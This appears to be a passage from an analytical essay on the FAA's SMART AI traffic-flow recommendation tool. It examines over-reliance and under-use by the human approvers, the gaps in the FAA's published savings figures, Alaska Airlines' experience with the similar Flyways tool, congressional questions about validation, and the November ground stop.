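FAA specialists in Washington look at SMART's output first, according to Ryan. They forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The table lists ways each group could make either error. These are inferences from research on other tools, not observations of SMART.

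| Who | Over-reliance | Under-use | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in Washington | They forward a plan based on old data because SMART is usually right | They discard a plan that looks odd, and nobody else ever sees it | A log of every recommendation, including discarded ones, with replays of a sample |
| Command centre staff | They assume the specialists have checked the plan | They prefer a familiar set of reroutes | Refusal rates on ordinary and stormy days |
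| Local managers | They accept a plan because two offices have already approved it | They reject a plan because they can't tell what it is for | The reason for each refusal, compared with the data SMART had |
| Controllers | They expect SMART to have prevented an overload and notice one late | They reverse a useful reroute | Time taken to notice overloads that SMART missed, and a count of reversed reroutes |

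Three approvals protect the service better than one only if each group checks something. Suppose SMART proposes sending six extra flights into an area where a controller went home ill an hour ago, and the staffing data doesn't yet show the absence. Only the local manager can know about it. If the manager assumes from the earlier approvals that somebody has checked the staffing, the plan will go through. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed as much as people working alone, which suggests that this could easily happen.

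Let $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ be the shares of bad recommendations that the specialists, the command centre and the local managers pass on, out of those that reach them. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be the shares of good ones that they reject. For the whole chain,

$$o = o_1 o_2 o_3 \qquad u = 1 - (1-u_1)(1-u_2)(1-u_3)$$

If each of the three groups passes on half of the bad recommendations it receives and rejects 10% of the good ones, only 12.5% of the bad ones get through all three, but 27% of the good ones are lost. If the command centre and the local managers trust the specialists and each pass on 90% of the bad ones that reach them, about 40% get through. The loss of good ones stays at 27% if each group still rejects 10% of them.

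Approvals also take time. If a flight leaves at 16:40 and the airline needs 25 minutes to prepare for a new route, all three groups have 15 minutes to approve a recommendation issued at 16:00. The airline may need some of that time too, since the FAA says SMART helps the agency and airlines agree on routes. A good recommendation that expires while awaiting approval has the same result as one that was rejected, but a log of refusals would not include it.

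### What 180 rerouted flights leave out

On 10 November the FAA said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is an average of 3.6 flights a day over 50 days, with total savings of 30 hours of flying time and a little over 14,000 gallons of fuel. These totals are modest, as might be expected from a first trial around three airports.

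The FAA did not say how many recommendations SMART made. If it made 200 and each concerned one flight, staff accepted 90% of them. If it made 2,000, they accepted 9%. Even the true acceptance rate would not show either error rate, because the 180 flights combine both "accepted" outcomes in the four-outcome table. A count of refusals, with reasons, would fill in part of the "refused" row.

The baseline for the 10 minutes is also unclear. Flow managers rerouted flights before SMART existed, and they might have given some of the 180 flights the same route without it. If the baseline is the route each airline originally filed, the figure includes any savings the managers would have made without SMART.

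The saving may also be a forecast instead of a measurement. If so, it is probably too high, because staff tend to choose the recommendations that look best. Suppose two new routes would each actually save five minutes, but the software predicts two minutes for one and eight for the other. Staff choose the second and record a saving of eight minutes instead of five.

Some flights can also do worse even when the average improves. If 150 flights each saved 14 minutes and 30 each lost 10 minutes, the average saving would still be 10 minutes. A reroute may also affect flights outside the 180 by filling airspace they were using. An evaluator would need to measure total delay across the region and the workload of the controllers who received the extra traffic.

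The published figures don't separate storms from quiet days. They cover 50 days of autumn, after the worst of the summer thunderstorms and before most of the winter snow. They also don't show that the reroutes are safe. If all 180 reroutes were independent and went without a problem, the true rate of dangerous reroutes could still be as high as about 1.7%.

In the national expansion, the FAA could have added the 22 centres in random order over several months. An evaluator could then have compared delays at centres with and without SMART on the same days, though only roughly, because many flights cross several centres. The FAA could still randomise when SMART's recommendations are displayed, hiding them on some days.

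### Alaska Airlines and a 32% acceptance rate

Air Space Intelligence had sold a similar tool, Flyways, to Alaska Airlines years earlier, which did publish an acceptance rate. In a six-month trial, Flyways found a way to save distance and fuel on 64% of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations, according to Flying's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence*. If each of those flights received one recommendation, the dispatchers changed about a fifth of all mainline flights.

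At first sight, this looks like under-use, since dispatchers left two-thirds of the recommendations unused. Whether it was depends on how many recommendations were better than the dispatchers' own plans. If *q* is that share and *a* the acceptance rate, then whenever *q* is larger than *a*,

$$\text{under-use rate} \geq \frac{q - a}{q}$$

If 80% of the recommendations were good, the dispatchers must have passed up at least 60% of the good ones. If half were good, the minimum is 36%. If only 32% were good, they may have made no mistakes. The airline's phrase "evaluated and accepted" also doesn't make clear whether dispatchers considered and rejected the other 68% or never had time to look at them.

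After the trial, Alaska extended Flyways to all its flights in the lower 48 states (Fortune, 2021). It was still in use in August 2026, when *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) described dispatchers near Seattle working with up to five screens each. A manager there said Flyways brings the information together for them. Five years of use suggests the airline finds the tool worth having, even if its dispatchers once turned down most of the advice.

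Alaska has also reported benefits, but as with the FAA's figures, it is not known what dispatchers would have done without the tool. Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool* reports savings of several minutes on short flights and up to 30 on transcontinental ones. Pasha Saleh, a director at the airline, pointed out that four minutes a flight adds up over 1,000 flights a day. The total would be about 67 hours a day if every flight saved four minutes, but only about 14 hours if dispatchers changed a fifth of the flights, as in the trial.

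The head of Air Space Intelligence called the technology "commercially proven" when the FAA announced the contract. Alaska's experience supports this for an airline planning its own flights, but SMART's recommendations affect every airline at once. A gap in the traffic that saves one airline four minutes may close if ten airlines send their flights through it. The FAA is better placed than any airline to prevent this, which is a good argument for a national tool, but Alaska's results can't show that SMART does prevent it.

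### The questions from Congress

Members of Congress have asked for much of the missing information. On 9 October, more than two dozen of them wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and FAA head Bryan Bedford, asking them to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They asked how the FAA records whether staff accept or override a recommendation, how much weight staff should give SMART, and whether controllers can override a plan that their local managers have accepted. They also asked how the software performs in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage.

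They understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days around Washington before using it nationwide, and asked what would count as success. Counting from 21 September, the 90 days end on 20 December, but the FAA expanded the system 40 days before that.

The letter warns that people over-rely on automated recommendations, especially when overworked, and cites the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The experiment with novice traffic flow managers supports the concern about workload. But staff may also ignore a large share of a tool's advice, as in the Alaska trial, and an evaluation that measured only over-reliance would miss this.

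The lawmakers also objected to the choice of Washington, where a passenger jet and a military helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. SMART does not tell controllers how to keep two aircraft apart, so the collision is weak evidence about the tool's risks. A more plausible danger is that a poor forecast sends too many aircraft to a controller who is already busy, and the FAA's tests should cover that.

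The lawmakers also asked whether SMART counts as high-impact AI, and the answer could decide which tests the law requires. A White House memorandum classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, so an agency must test it before use, have its effects independently reviewed and train the operators. The FAA describes SMART as a planning layer beside its existing systems. If the government accepts that such a tool is not part of traffic control, some of these duties may not apply. But SMART's recommendations change where aircraft fly, so the lawmakers have good reason to ask for the decision in writing.

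According to the letter, several sources said that frontline staff heard about the launch only days ahead or not at all. The sources are anonymous, but America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), citing an Ars Technica article, reports that the controllers' union has said it had no part in designing or testing SMART. The FAA may therefore have missed local facts that controllers could have supplied, and some staff first encountered the tool with no idea of when it goes wrong, though this does not show that the tool is bad.

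In June the head of Airlines for America, the airlines' trade body, welcomed SMART as an encouraging step. By September, airline officials were saying that it was not "ready to immediately transform flight operations", according to press coverage quoted in the letter. These positions are compatible, since an airline can want the system and still think that the FAA is moving too fast. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reports other critics' view that SMART won't solve bigger problems with air traffic control.

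The FAA's main defence is that SMART only recommends and that people make the decisions. This does not answer the concern about automation bias, because those people may rely too heavily on the recommendations. Bedford has also argued that staff already manage thousands of scheduling conflicts a day that end up as delays, and that solving them before departure would reduce controllers' workload. This is a fair argument against waiting, since delays continue while there is no good tool. Ryan notes that the FAA did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training when it announced the national expansion.

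### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after that announcement, the FAA stopped all departures in the country for more than four hours. Radar data and communications with aircraft had become unreliable while more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Airlines had diverted at least 827 flights by early evening. Some people immediately blamed SMART, though the timing was their only evidence.

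The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause of the nationwide ground stop. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the agency's old telecommunications network, according to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026). Duffy said SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft near airports and between them. The Homeland Security Secretary said investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or interference by AI, although they were still looking for the underlying cause.

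SMART's separation from STARS and ERAM prevents a software fault in SMART from spreading directly to a controller's radar screen. However, a bad recommendation can still affect traffic if staff approve it. The ground stop left hundreds of aircraft and crews in the wrong places, the kind of disruption in which a planning tool might be most useful. There appears to be no public information on whether staff used SMART to plan the recovery or whether its forecasts were accurate.

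Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. They said they had received no substantive proof that anyone had properly validated the system before the national expansion (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). They asked which data the FAA had used for validation and how air traffic control would keep running if SMART failed. Some of them had already requested an audit in October.

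The letter also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. The reports are unconfirmed, but they matter for any evaluation of SMART that depends on staff giving honest reasons for their overrides.

The lawmakers asked for a reply by 30 November, and none appears to have become public by 5 December.
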